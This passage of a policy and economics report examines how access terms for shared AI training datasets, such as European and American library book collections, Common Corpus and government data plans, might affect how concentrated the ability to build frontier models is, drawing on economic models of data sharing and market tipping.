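# Access terms for shared AI training datasets and the concentration of AI capability

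## Shared training datasets, access terms and concentration: the basic ideas

A shared training dataset is a collection of data assembled for many developers to use in training AI models. Governments, libraries and non-profit groups have proposed such datasets, hoping to help more developers build capable systems. Every proposal has to set access terms, which are the rules on who may use the data, for what purpose, at what price and where, and what users may pass on. Some terms let anyone download the whole dataset, while others allow access only to approved users. Whether access terms influence who can build the strongest models depends first on how training data affects a model's capabilities.

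### How a general model learns from data

A general model can perform many tasks, including some that its developer never specifically trained it to do. Language models are the most familiar kind. To make one, a developer gathers a large body of text, called a corpus, and uses software to split it into tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. The model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, the conventions of computer code and much else that helps it predict text. Developers call this stage pretraining. In a later stage, they train the model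 on worked examples and practice tasks to make it a usable assistant.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that Motif Technologies pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific material, code, mathematics, and legal and financial text, with extra weight on Korean and other languages. Several of the largest developers no longer publish such figures. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. Dataset sizes usually refer to distinct material, and Our World in Data (2026) counts each example once, however often the model trains on it.

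Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens; a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters but uses only 13.2 billion for each token, so the rule gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP, to identify models that pose systemic risks. The research organisation Epoch AI regards training compute as a useful proxy for what a model can do, and by about mid-2025 it had found 33 publicly disclosed models above the European threshold. A start-up that receives ten trillion tokens free still has to pay for the processors to train on them.

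The value of a corpus depends on what it contains as well as its size. *Meta-rater* (2025) tested the effect of breadth by selecting training text from a single source, the web archive Common Crawl. Results fell in all three categories of task, most of all in commonsense reasoning, even though the method still picked out high-quality text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) trained three models on different versions of an openly shared dataset, at a scale of 100 billion tokens. The model trained on the whole mixture scored 0.47 on a test of school mathematics. The score was 0.41 without the web text and 0.03 without the instruction, reasoning and mathematics material. A small component can evidently matter more for a given skill than the bulk of the corpus.

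Breadth also helps a model handle material unlike anything in its training set, which is the ability that makes it general. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studied a model that links pictures with captions, and found that training on a wider range of visual styles improved performance on styles the model had never seen. Some added styles helped a lot, while a few did slight harm. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the number of contexts in which a model met each fact, and found that high diversity gave the best results only with enough training. With less training, an intermediate level worked better. If that holds for large corpora, a developer with plenty of compute gains more from a broad dataset than a developer with little.

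Where text is scarce, the size of the corpus can also limit the size of the model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that the size of its corpus, 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, was the binding constraint on how large a model could sensibly be trained.

### Shared datasets, shared models and the open web

A developer can also share a finished model as an open-weight release, publishing the parameters so that anyone can run or adapt the model. The recipient avoids the cost of pretraining but inherits the original developer's choices about what to include in the training data. The recipient of a shared dataset can inspect the material, remove parts, add more and train a new model from scratch, but must find the compute to do so. Developers often share a model without its training data, as Google has done with its Gemma models.

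Data that developers merely find on the web is a separate case. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) sorts data into four types. Open data, such as OpenStreetMap's map data, comes with permission for anyone to use and share it. Public data is reachable without a password and can vanish when a site closes. Obtainable data requires a step such as getting a licence or a subscription, and unshareable data is off limits for reasons of privacy, contract or ownership. A web page that a crawler can reach therefore may not come with permission to train on it, and its owner may post an opt-out, a signal that developers should not use the material for training. Common Crawl is a borderline case because it is a collection that many developers build on, but Tarkowski counts it as public data, not open data.

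### Five dimensions of access terms

The admission rule sets who may use the data. It can admit everyone, or only certain groups, such as registered users, universities, small firms or residents of one country. It can also be an exclusivity clause, a contract term that keeps the data from other users, usually for a set number of years. A purpose restriction separately limits what the data may be used for. For example, it may allow medical research but forbid training general models.

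Access to a dataset can be free, charged per item or sold for a fixed fee. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, record both kinds of charge in private deals, including $5,000 per book title at HarperCollins and the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit. Per-item pricing lets a small developer buy a small amount, while a fixed fee takes a far larger share of its budget than of a large developer's, even when both are offered the same terms.

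Access terms set where data may be processed, from the user's own machines to a secure enclave, a controlled facility where approved users analyse data that may not leave it. Rules on what users may pass on cover copies of the data, improved versions of it and models trained on it. These rules also affect how well the other terms work. If a user with access may publish a model, outsiders can train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of the benefit of data they never saw.

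Four invented datasets show how the dimensions combine.

| | Newspaper archive | Textbook corpus | Broadcast archive | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone | Anyone | Universities and firms with under 500 staff | Accredited health researchers |
| Purpose | Any | Any | Training any model | Health research; no general models |
| Price | Free | Free below $100 million in yearly revenue, a fee above | Free | A charge to cover costs |
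| Where | Anywhere | Anywhere | Data centres in the home country | Secure enclave |
| Passing on | Everything | Copies and improved versions, on the same terms | Trained models, but no recordings | Checked statistical results |

The newspaper archive has open access, so anyone may download and use it without asking, including for commercial purposes. The hospital records have gated access, so using them requires approval, registration, payment, a stated purpose or membership of an admitted group. The textbook corpus falls between the two, with what can be called conditional openness. Access is broad, but large commercial users must pay and everyone must give improvements back.

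The broadcast archive is also gated, but its likely effect is very different from that of the hospital records. It gives an entrant, a developer trying to reach the front, data that an incumbent already there cannot lawfully download, whereas the hospital records add nothing to anyone's general model. A large incumbent would find the textbook corpus more open than the broadcast archive, and so would a small firm without access to a data centre in the right country, though for a different reason. Access can range from open to gated along several dimensions, so the label alone is not enough to determine who gains.

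### Governed commons and open access

Advocates of shared data often speak of a commons, a term whose technical meaning differs from open access. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, traces that meaning to an argument about pastures. In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued that herders would ruin unrestricted land, because each keeps the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Elinor Ostrom later pointed out that Hardin had described land without rules. Many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems belonged to communities with defined membership that made and enforced their own rules, and some had lasted for centuries.

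Unlike a pasture, a dataset is non-rival, so one party's copy leaves no less for the next. But its upkeep can fall short. Somebody has to host the files, document them, correct errors, track where each item came from and defend the licence, and under pure open access every user can leave that work to others. Ostrom's eight design principles for lasting commons address this problem. They call for clear boundaries around the resource and its community, and for rules that tie what members take to what they contribute. Those affected have a say in changing the rules. Monitors answer to the members, penalties increase with the seriousness of the offence, and members can resolve disputes locally at low cost. Outside authorities respect the community's right to organise, and large systems work in nested layers.

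A commons differs from other arrangements in who makes the rules, which may be strict or loose. For example, a cooperative whose members vote to let anyone download their recordings runs a commons with open access. A company that screens every applicant for its data is controlling access, but it is not running a commons. Usage varies, though. Tarkowski applies "data commons" to the whole spectrum from open data to limited sharing for the public interest, and often includes a duty to give improvements back. Tarkowski also concedes that few of the proposed frameworks have worked in practice and even fewer have grown large.

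### Three meanings of concentration

People who call AI concentrated may mean that few developers can train frontier models, the strongest models of their time. No one can observe that ability directly, so researchers look at its inputs and outputs. For inputs, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many processors five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The median estimates range from 615,000 at SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million at OpenAI, with wide margins of error, and they include chips used to serve customers as well as to train models. For outputs, Stanford HAI attributes 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. That list is a hand-picked selection of important models and does not cover every model released.

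Concentration can also mean that few firms hold the market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and the U.S. Department of Justice treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives an effective number of equal-sized firms, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, explains. For language-model services, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to a rise from about 2.2 effective firms to 4.8. The paper calls the later figure moderate concentration, but it is still above the Justice Department's current threshold for high concentration. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*,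 notes that even several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

Concentration can also refer to the gap in ability between the first developer and a follower, which depends on the follower. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on the answers of competing models, Stanford HAI found fewer than 25 points between the top four in March 2026, down from about 97 a year earlier. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to more than 3%. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at four months for early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

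These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose four developers each train a frontier model and hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market. The cost of a frontier training run then rises so much that two of them stop training and sell adapted open-weight models instead. A fifth firm enters the market doing the same, and the shares become 25, 25, 20, 15 and 15 percent. The two developers that still train frontier models have similarly capable models.

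| Measure | Before | After | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers able to train a frontier model | 4 | 2 | Rises |
| Market concentration (HHI) | 3,000 | 2,100 | Falls |
| Second developer's lag behind the first | 10 months | 4 months | Falls |

The example is invented, but the Stanford figures show a similar pattern. The survey describes frontier systems as increasingly concentrated among a few organisations, but also describes the leading models as converging. A shared dataset could likewise help a dozen firms sell useful services without increasing the number that can train frontier models. Concentration of capability is the degree to which the ability to build the strongest models lies with few developers, and its opposite is diffusion. Gaps in ability are better evidence of concentration than market shares, which also depend on price, brand and distribution.

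### From terms to concentration

Access terms can affect concentration only through three steps. The terms determine who gets the data, the data affects what a model can do, and the abilities of different developers' models affect how concentrated the field is. If any step fails, the terms have no effect on concentration. Generous terms change little if the admitted users lack compute, or if the dataset repeats text that everyone has already crawled. Even a dataset that improves every model may leave the field as concentrated as before, because incumbents can download it too. The gap narrows only if entrants gain more from it than incumbents do. Economic theory predicts how the three steps fit together. Observation of today's data supply and of gated datasets tests the first step, training experiments test the second, and natural experiments (studies that use a change outside the researcher's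 control) mainly test the first and third. Forced sharing of search data tests all three steps in a neighbouring industry.

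## What is proposed: shared collections and the terms they set

Since 2024, libraries, non-profit groups, governments and at least one large developer have proposed shared training datasets. Their proposals are relevant to the first step, how access terms affect who gets the data. Most describe intentions, because developers can so far download only two of the collections described here, Harvard's Institutional Books and the French-led Common Corpus. Several proposals also make claims about competition, which depend on the later steps as well, but none tests those claims.

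### The workshops on a books data commons

In February 2024 Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of open copyright licences, held workshops with the European think tank Open Future and with Proteus Strategies on whether AI developers could share a large collection of digitised books. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for wanting one. Books contain long connected passages and are usually edited, and library collections can cover centuries and languages that the web neglects.

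Access to books was very unequal. Google had scanned 40 million of them, and Tarkowski and colleagues estimated that a comparable effort would cost another company many hundreds of millions of dollars. For books still in copyright, money alone would not be enough. Most are out of print, no official register lists their owners, and few owners actively manage the rights, so a developer often cannot find anyone to pay for permission.

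The participants then discussed access terms. One option was to let everyone download the collection, as with The Pile, an earlier open collection of training text. Another was to admit only authorised users, which would let the organisers require responsible use and charge for upkeep. Large commercial users might also pay into a fund for writers. Tarkowski and colleagues did not favour either option. They thought that a shared collection could lower barriers for new developers, but warned that the benefits might still go to a few large firms if AI became a winner-takes-most market.

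### The European Books Data Commons

Open Future's *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* (2025) developed the idea into a plan for European libraries to pool digitised books that are out of copyright. It proposed conditional openness, under which research and other non-commercial uses would be free, but commercial developers might have to register, declare a purpose and pay. The main reason was to cover running costs, which Open Future expected to be €500,000 to €750,000 a year. It knew of no public funding that would last, so it looked for money from the companies that would use the data.

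The outline grouped users by purpose, with separate categories for non-commercial use, open-source models and commercial models. It had no category for small companies, so a start-up with ten staff would have been in the same group as Google, though the libraries could have chosen to waive its payment.

The National Library of the Netherlands and the Europeana Foundation, which runs a shared European platform for digitised heritage, then commissioned Open Future's *European Books Data Commons feasibility study* (2026). Open Future interviewed fourteen experts and stakeholders and put its draft plans to eight libraries. Several institutions wanted conditions on access so that they could earn revenue, control commercial use or include books still in copyright. But others would hardly consider taking part unless access was unrestricted, because they believed anyone should be able to use public-domain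 material for any purpose without permission.

The institutions that wanted conditions also disagreed about which ones to set. The conditions they wanted included registration, a declared purpose, limits on commercial use, a source of revenue, and a guarantee that users would not pass the data on. Open Future judged that contracts could handle the first three, but that guaranteeing revenue and controlling whether users pass the data on would need far more expensive arrangements, such as facilities where users process the data on site.

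The recommended plan puts open access first. In the first phase, libraries contribute scans of public-domain books without restrictions, and the service turns them into text and publishes the results for anyone to use. A later, optional phase would let readers retrieve individual books. Conditional access, also optional, would follow only if libraries committed substantial collections that they would otherwise withhold.

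Open Future gave mostly practical reasons for this order. A system that met every library's wishes would be too complex, and experience at Europeana suggested that features built to meet contributors' stated needs often go unused. Open Future did not investigate whether open release spreads capability more widely than conditional release, so its recommendation is weak evidence on that question. The interviews are evidence that terms affect what libraries contribute, since a library that insists on conditions cannot contribute its books to the first phase.

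Open access to the collection would not favour European developers, although Open Future presents it as a help to them. A company in California or Shenzhen could download the same files. Google would gain least, because it already holds copies of the estimated 4.5 million volumes it scanned for European libraries. The release would therefore reduce Google's advantage over rivals of any size, but would do little by itself to narrow the gap between a start-up and another large developer.

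The project is at an early stage. Exclusivity clauses in the libraries' contracts with Google still hold back at least 2 million volumes, although Open Future expects Google to shorten them. Open Future's *A feasibility study for a European Books Data Commons* (2026) proposes a small pilot as the next step, processing about 50,000 books for roughly €75,000. The plan is to publish the results by the end of 2026 and release the first full datasets in mid-2027.

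A complete service for up to 3 million volumes would cost less than €1 million a year to run. Converting all the scans to text again with newer software would add a one-off €241,000 to €2.4 million. Open Future hopes that AI factories (computing centres in a European Union programme) will do this work in exchange for access to the datasets. Everyone would have access anyway, so the AI factories would in effect be sponsoring the work.

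### The Public Interest Corpus and Transparent Books

The main American project chose controlled access. Dan Cohen, dean of the library at Northeastern University, and Dave Hansen, who directs the writers' organisation Authors Alliance, proposed a library-led books collection in May 2024. They suggested in Humane Ingenuity, Cohen's newsletter, that libraries could treat academic researchers, small market entrants and large commercial companies differently. The Mellon Foundation, an American grant-maker, then paid for a planning project called the Public Interest Corpus.

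The intended group of users narrowed during planning. In Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus Update* (2025), the project team recommended serving mainly academic users, citing recent court rulings on AI training and a growing gap between companies and universities in access to books. Nine days later, Authors Alliance's *Releasing The Public Interest Corpus Principles and Goals* (2025) still listed equitable access for "small, medium, and large organizations" as its first principle, and objected to barriers that in practice reserve books data for the wealthiest technology companies.

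The team published its final report in April 2026. According to Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus*, the report recommends a service that would let academic and non-profit researchers obtain books in bulk for computation. Students and the public would get tools for finding books.

Copyright law explains much of this choice. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and courts have accepted computer analysis of books on that basis. In 2025, two rulings in cases against Anthropic and Meta extended this reasoning to AI training. Another court that year ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied material from a legal research service to train a competing tool. Authors Alliance recommended keeping to non-commercial research, where the legal precedents are most favourable.

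The restriction allows the collection to include books that an open one would have to exclude. HathiTrust, a digital library that American research libraries founded to preserve their scanned books, was the natural host for the project. In 2024 Tarkowski and colleagues reported that about 58% of its more than 18 million volumes were in copyright. Under restricted access, a university could therefore get far more material than it could from an open release, while a commercial start-up would get none.

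The planners nevertheless presented the project as an answer to concentration. *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2026) quotes the final report's argument that unequal access to training data helps cause concentration, as do money and computing power. The proposed service would require users to prove their identity and would keep the data in a secure environment. Its effect beyond universities depends largely on whether companies may use models that academics have trained on the books, which Authors Alliance left to a future data-sharing agreement. If companies may use them, both start-ups and incumbents would benefit indirectly.

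Authors Alliance (2026) announced the successor project, Transparent Books, in August 2026. HathiTrust, whose collection now exceeds 19 million volumes, will receive $5 million from Mellon over five years. The partners plan to supply text and images for academic and non-commercial purposes. Their examples include text mining and the creation of specialised language models, but not general models. The press release reproduced in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026) confirms that the plan includes in-copyright books and that HathiTrust will deliver the collection for non-commercial AI research and development.

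This would be a real change for universities. HathiTrust's research centre lets approved users analyse books on its own servers, but Tarkowski and colleagues found that its tools were unsuitable for training AI. According to HathiTrust's *HTRC Transition FAQ*, the library will stop funding the centre by the end of 2026 and continue some of its services in another form. The price of the proposed service has not been settled. During the planning phase, Authors Alliance expected a start-up period of four to five years, after which member institutions would provide most of the money. Universities that are not members might then find it harder to get access, depending on the rules.

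### Harvard's Institutional Books

Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative restricts access to a collection of books that are out of copyright. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which contains 983,004 volumes (242 billion tokens) that Google scanned from Harvard's library. Anyone may use the catalogue data, but users must accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details to download the text. The team postponed general release of the page images but offered to share them with researchers and libraries. It called these restrictions "minor friction" that could help build relationships and common norms.

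In June 2026, the Institutional Data Initiative's *institutional-books-1.0* page still carried early-access terms. Under these terms, users may not redistribute the data, and they may share derived works only if these could not substitute for the original. Open-source projects may use the data if they have no commercial ties. People who work for a company, or who want to train a model commercially, must write to the initiative first. The terms list no price, so a start-up cannot budget for the data before asking.

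The initiative intends these restrictions to be temporary. Greg Leppert, its executive director, told a mailing list for Wikimedia researchers that the terms were an experiment in favouring open and non-commercial users while gaining support from commercial ones. He wanted to eventually release the whole collection, including the scans, on more traditional open terms. Microsoft and OpenAI had supported the work with unrestricted gifts. The published terms treat these donors the same as a commercial start-up, since both have to ask for permission.

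In *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, Leppert, Cargnelutti and Brobston also want the initiative to bring the AI community's work back to the libraries, for example through better processing of the text. They report that some developers scrape library websites so heavily that services to ordinary readers suffer. They list developing foundation models, or general models, as one of the collection's main uses. Its long texts are useful for that purpose, and about half of the content is in languages other than English. Non-commercial laboratories can start this work at once, without the negotiation required of companies.

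### Common Corpus and Mistral's archive

Anyone may use Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) because it includes only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence, though some of the licences require users to credit the author or share adaptations on the same terms. The collection contains almost 2 trillion tokens of government documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, computer code and web material.

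Langlais and colleagues wanted to protect developers from legal trouble. Copyright complaints had forced the removal of Books3, a widely used dataset of books, and the withdrawal of GEITje, a Dutch language model. Those who lost their investment in such cases were often independent developers or small research organisations. Clear permissions probably matter more to them than to a large company, which can afford lawyers and settlements.

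Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus is too small to train a large model on its own. Recent models with published training data sizes used between 14 and 36 trillion tokens. The team trained two models on the corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and judged both comparable to others of their size. However, Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 scored higher than the larger model on all three tests, though only slightly on one.

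Digitised books could add a substantial amount of text. The Harvard volumes average about 246,000 tokens each. If other library books are of similar length, the European project's 3 million volumes would contain about 0.7 trillion tokens, and HathiTrust's 19 million would contain about 4.7 trillion before duplicates are removed. HathiTrust's gated American collection would be more than twice the size of Common Corpus, and the open European collection would be little more than a third of its size. None of these collections comes close to the amount of text used to train the leading models.

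A dataset's size matters less if its material is new. Langlais and colleagues compared their dataset, Common Corpus, with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a popular dataset of web pages, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. Much of Common Corpus is therefore text that a developer would not get from an ordinary web crawl.

Mistral, the French AI developer, has also called for unrestricted access. According to Open Future, Mistral asked the EU in its 2026 policy paper to create a central, multilingual archive of public-domain works for AI training, including art, historical records and scientific data as well as books. The request is good evidence of demand, but Mistral might have had to pay under the conditional model of 2025.

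### Public data banks and government plans

*Unlocking AI for All* (Frazier, 2024) proposed public data banks open only to "qualifying AI labs and research entities". This plan is the most direct attempt to reduce concentration, because it would withhold data from the firms that already have the most. Frazier argued that the leading developers collected data from their own products, or from the web when it was less restricted. Since then, websites have blocked crawlers and rights holders have gone to court. Large companies can buy licences instead, but newcomers may not be able to.

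The plan depends on an admission test that Frazier did not specify. A start-up would presumably stop qualifying at some size, and a research group might lose some of its access once it began selling products. Frazier also asked whether the data bank should take a share of the income from models trained on its data. Unlike an upfront fee, this charge would cost an unsuccessful start-up almost nothing. The proposal is an essay, not a government plan. Frazier conceded that data might become less important as laboratories reached diminishing returns.

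The EU has gone further towards building a supply of data. Its 2025 Data Union Strategy aims to give European developers access to high-quality data, including cultural heritage, and the European Commission wants to make 30 million heritage objects available for AI. Data Labs would take material from the EU's data spaces (shared systems for particular sectors) and prepare it for use in AI factories. According to Open Future, the labs' design and mandate were still unsettled in July 2026. If developers receive the data mainly through AI factories, those with computing time there will have an advantage even when the data is nominally open.

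In the UK, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended that the government identify at least five valuable public datasets for AI researchers and companies, as part of its planned National Data Library. It also recommended a copyright-cleared collection of British media that the country could license internationally. The public datasets would be a public service and the media collection a commercial product, so their terms could be very different. The plan did not set admission rules or prices for either.

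In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a licence that would let every developer train on any copyrighted work to which it had lawful access. Rights holders could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties from their revenue once they sold a product, and a single organisation would collect the money, so a new company would owe little at first. But the licence would not supply the data. A start-up would still need to buy, scan or crawl the works, which is where large developers have their advantage.

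The table gives the terms of the main proposals.

| Collection or plan | Who may use it | Purpose | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Books Data Commons, first phase | Anyone | Any | Free | Pilot planned for 2026 |
| European Books Data Commons, optional conditional phase | Users who accept the conditions | May exclude commercial use | Undecided | Depends on demand from libraries |
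| Transparent Books | Academic and other non-commercial users | Research, including specialised models | Undecided | Five-year grant announced August 2026 |
| Institutional Books | Registered users; companies must ask first | Non-commercial, unless agreed otherwise | Free; no published commercial price | Available on early-access terms in June 2026 |
| Common Corpus | Anyone | Any | Free | Available |
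| Mistral's archive | Anyone | Any | Not specified | Proposed in 2026 |
| Public data banks | Qualifying laboratories and researchers | Possibly approved projects only | Possibly a share of income | Proposed in 2024 |
| Indian licence | Any developer with lawful access to the works | AI training | Royalty on revenue | Proposed in December 2025 |

### The dispute over conditions

Supporters of open access argue that access restrictions tend to favour those who can pay or qualify, even when the organisers intend the opposite. Someone has to decide who qualifies, applicants have to prove that they do, and commercial users may have to negotiate a price. A large company has lawyers and a licensing budget for this, while a start-up or a volunteer project may have neither. Although Authors Alliance prefers restricted access, it describes a similar burden on researchers who need many books and have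 to approach numerous sources, each with its own prices, policies and licences.

Supporters of access conditions reply that the terms can favour small users if they take size into account. Tarkowski and colleagues suggest different requirements for well-resourced, high-volume users, and Frazier would give access only to developers that need the help. A fee based on revenue would cost a new company very little.

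The reply is sound in principle, but the gated book collections do not work that way. Harvard's terms, the European outline of 2025 and Transparent Books all separate commercial from non-commercial users, which puts a start-up in the same category as an incumbent. The incumbent can afford to scan books itself, but the start-up usually cannot. For books that libraries could lawfully publish, these restrictions leave commercial entrants worse off than open access would.

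A size test would be hard to apply. A company might outgrow the limit between two training runs, or a large firm might apply through a small subsidiary, so the organisers would need to check accounts and ownership regularly. Conditions on conduct would be harder still to apply, since Tarkowski and colleagues expected that even defining good behaviour would be difficult. Any organisation that takes on this work needs more staff, and so more income from its users.

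The argument for conditions is that open access mainly subsidizes the firms that need it least. The largest developers can download the data along with everyone else, but they have the most computing power, staff and customers, so they can probably turn the same text into a better model and earn more from it. If the market rewards the leader heavily, even a slight improvement could be very valuable to them. The libraries that preserved and prepared the books receive nothing.

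Supporters of open access can answer that the gap would still narrow, because a firm gains little from a second copy of a book. If an incumbent already holds 2.5 million of the 3 million books in a shared collection, it gains half a million, while an entrant that had none gains all 3 million. This answer is convincing for material that the large developers have already scanned or bought, but less so for books that most of them lack, which probably include many older works in the smaller European languages. The number of books is also only a rough guide to the gain in ability, because an entrant without enough computing power might get less from 3 million new books than the incumbent gets from half a million.

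Access conditions can also make a collection larger. Transparent Books can work with in-copyright volumes because it limits who may use them, and some European libraries will contribute only if they can set terms. A developer without access may prefer a smaller open collection, while one with access may prefer the larger restricted one. The two approaches therefore can't be ranked the same way for universities and commercial start-ups.

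Restrictions on access may also push companies towards other sources. Open Future reports that automated scraping of library websites has become unmanageable, and argues that the demand will continue whether or not libraries provide an official channel. A company that cannot get access may keep scraping. But an official channel with modest conditions might reduce scraping if companies find it cheaper and easier than scraping. Harvard's requirement to write first may be light enough for that, but a ban on commercial use would not be.

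Who has a claim to payment depends on whether a book is still in copyright. If it is, writers and publishers have a claim, and Tarkowski and colleagues discuss a fund for them that large commercial users would pay into. Nobody holds rights in the text of a public-domain book, so the claim comes from the library that looks after it. Open Future replies that keeping the public out is hard to justify, because public institutions hold these books and public money helped to digitise them.

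Libraries could raise money without restricting the data. Wikimedia Enterprise, for example, charges high-volume commercial users for services that deliver Wikipedia's freely available content. Open Future has suggested a levy on commercial AI systems that use publicly available information. Either method would let a start-up download the books for free and collect money from companies that do well. The paid service would need enough customers, however, and the levy would need legislation. Meanwhile, storage for the European collection alone would cost about €90,000 a year at full scale.

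## What economic theory predicts

Whether open access helps entrants more than incumbents depends on what data each already holds and how extra data affects a firm that is behind. Economists have modelled both factors, mostly for companies that learn from their own users, such as search engines. These models can show what conditions are needed for access terms to change who leads a market, but not whether those conditions hold for AI developers, whose pretraining text comes largely from books and web pages.

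### Non-rival data and the cost of hoarding

Any number of firms can use the same data at once. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) model what happens when firms own data and decide whether to sell it. Each firm makes its own product from labour and data. Every unit it sells yields a unit of data at no extra cost, as a car maker might collect driving records whenever its customers drive. Firms can also buy each other's data. In the main numerical example, doubling a firm's data directly raises its output by only about 4%.

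A firm that sells its data earns money but also raises the risk that a competitor will replace the firm. Jones and Tonetti assume that this risk grows with the square of the share of data sold. In their example, a firm that sold all its data could expect to last about five years. Firms therefore sell little of their data, even though they would keep their own copy.

| Who controls the data | Share that other firms use | Welfare, compared with the best outcome |
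|---|---|---|
| A planner who maximises welfare | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers, who may sell it | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms, which may sell it | 13% | 92.5% |
| Firms, which may not sell it | 0% | 39.6% |

The planner limits sharing only because people in the model lose privacy when firms use their data. Public-domain books involve almost no such loss, so the same reasoning would favour giving them to everyone.

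In the model, the benefit of sharing data keeps growing with the economy if every firm shares with a quarter of the others. If every firm shares with only ten others, the benefit stops growing, and in the long run the result resembles a ban on selling data. Limiting access to a fixed list of institutions would therefore eventually sacrifice far more of the benefit than limiting it to a fixed proportion of the field.

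The model is seriously limited for studying concentration, though, because all its firms are alike. Sharing makes them all more productive, and none gets ahead or catches up. The model explains why owners may withhold data that others could use, which concerns the first step from access terms to concentration, but it gives no reason to expect that entrants would gain more than incumbents. Jones and Tonetti note that firms in such an economy would like to merge into one that could use all the data. They also present their figures as an illustration of the forces at work, and the very low welfare under a ban depends on every firm's data being equally useful to every other firm.

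Critics also question the premise that data is non-rival. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* argues that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas accept that data is non-rival in principle but point to practical exceptions. For example, a benchmark becomes less useful to everyone if its questions leak into training data. Data also goes unsold, they argue, because buyers cannot judge its quality without seeing it and can copy it once they have.

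Competition does not always lead firms to hoard data. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* (Bhargava, Dubus, Ronayne and colleagues, 2025) finds that a specialist firm may choose to share its data with a large technology company that enters its market, even for free.

Data is non-rival, so a developer with an exclusive corpus can still use all of it after others get a copy. But it loses part of its lead, because it is no longer the only one with the data.

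### Why a market might tip to one firm

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models a market in which a firm's lead can help it get further ahead. Two firms compete on quality, taking turns to invest in improvements, and the better product attracts more users. Users produce data by using the service, and the more users a firm had in the previous period, the less it pays for its next improvement.

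In the model, raising quality by x costs a firm γx²/2 + αx(1 − D), where D is the firm's previous market share, γ measures how hard improvement is in general, and α measures how much user data matters. With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, an improvement of 0.5 costs 0.165 for a firm with 80% of the market and 0.285 for a firm with 20%. The larger firm can improve more cheaply, so it attracts more users, and its cost advantage grows.

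Given enough time, the market tips to one firm from almost any starting point. Afterwards, neither firm has much reason to innovate. The loser knows the winner could match any improvement at lower cost, and the winner already has the customers. An entrant with better technology may stay out because it would start with no user data.

If the firms have to share their user data, the second part of the cost disappears. Both then pay γx²/2 whatever their market shares, so having more users no longer makes the next improvement cheaper. One firm might still win because it started far ahead, but the mechanism that made tipping almost inevitable no longer operates. Total welfare can rise or fall, because two active firms may both spend money on improvements that one could have made. Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulations suggest that sharing is worthwhile where user data matters a lot. Most measurements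 of how much it matters in practice come from search engines.

The main objection is to the assumption that quality can rise forever. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a ceiling, the smaller firm could catch up once the leader got close to it. The cycle also requires firms to use their data advantage to improve their product. An economist quoted in PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the 'Data Equals Power' Narrative* says the cycle stops when firms use the data mainly to extract more money from users.

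A shared corpus of books would not have the effect that sharing has in this model, because the cycle depends on data that each firm's users keep producing, and a single release of text leaves that data private. The release might improve an entrant's starting position, but in the model that position affects which firm wins and hardly ever affects whether any firm wins. For a developer of general models, the closest equivalent to search logs would be users' conversations with its assistant, which none of the library proposals includes.

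Current evidence does not fit strong tipping very well either. The Stanford survey found that the top models have been getting closer to each other in ability. This is a weak test, however, because their developers all already have many users and a great deal of money, and tipping may take longer to appear.

### When data gives a lasting advantage

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, are more optimistic about entrants. Their model lets firms set prices, which Prüfer and Schottmüller's does not. In the model, a product's value to customers combines what it would be worth without customer data and what the firm has learned from past customers. A firm that is behind can sell below cost to attract customers and learn from them.

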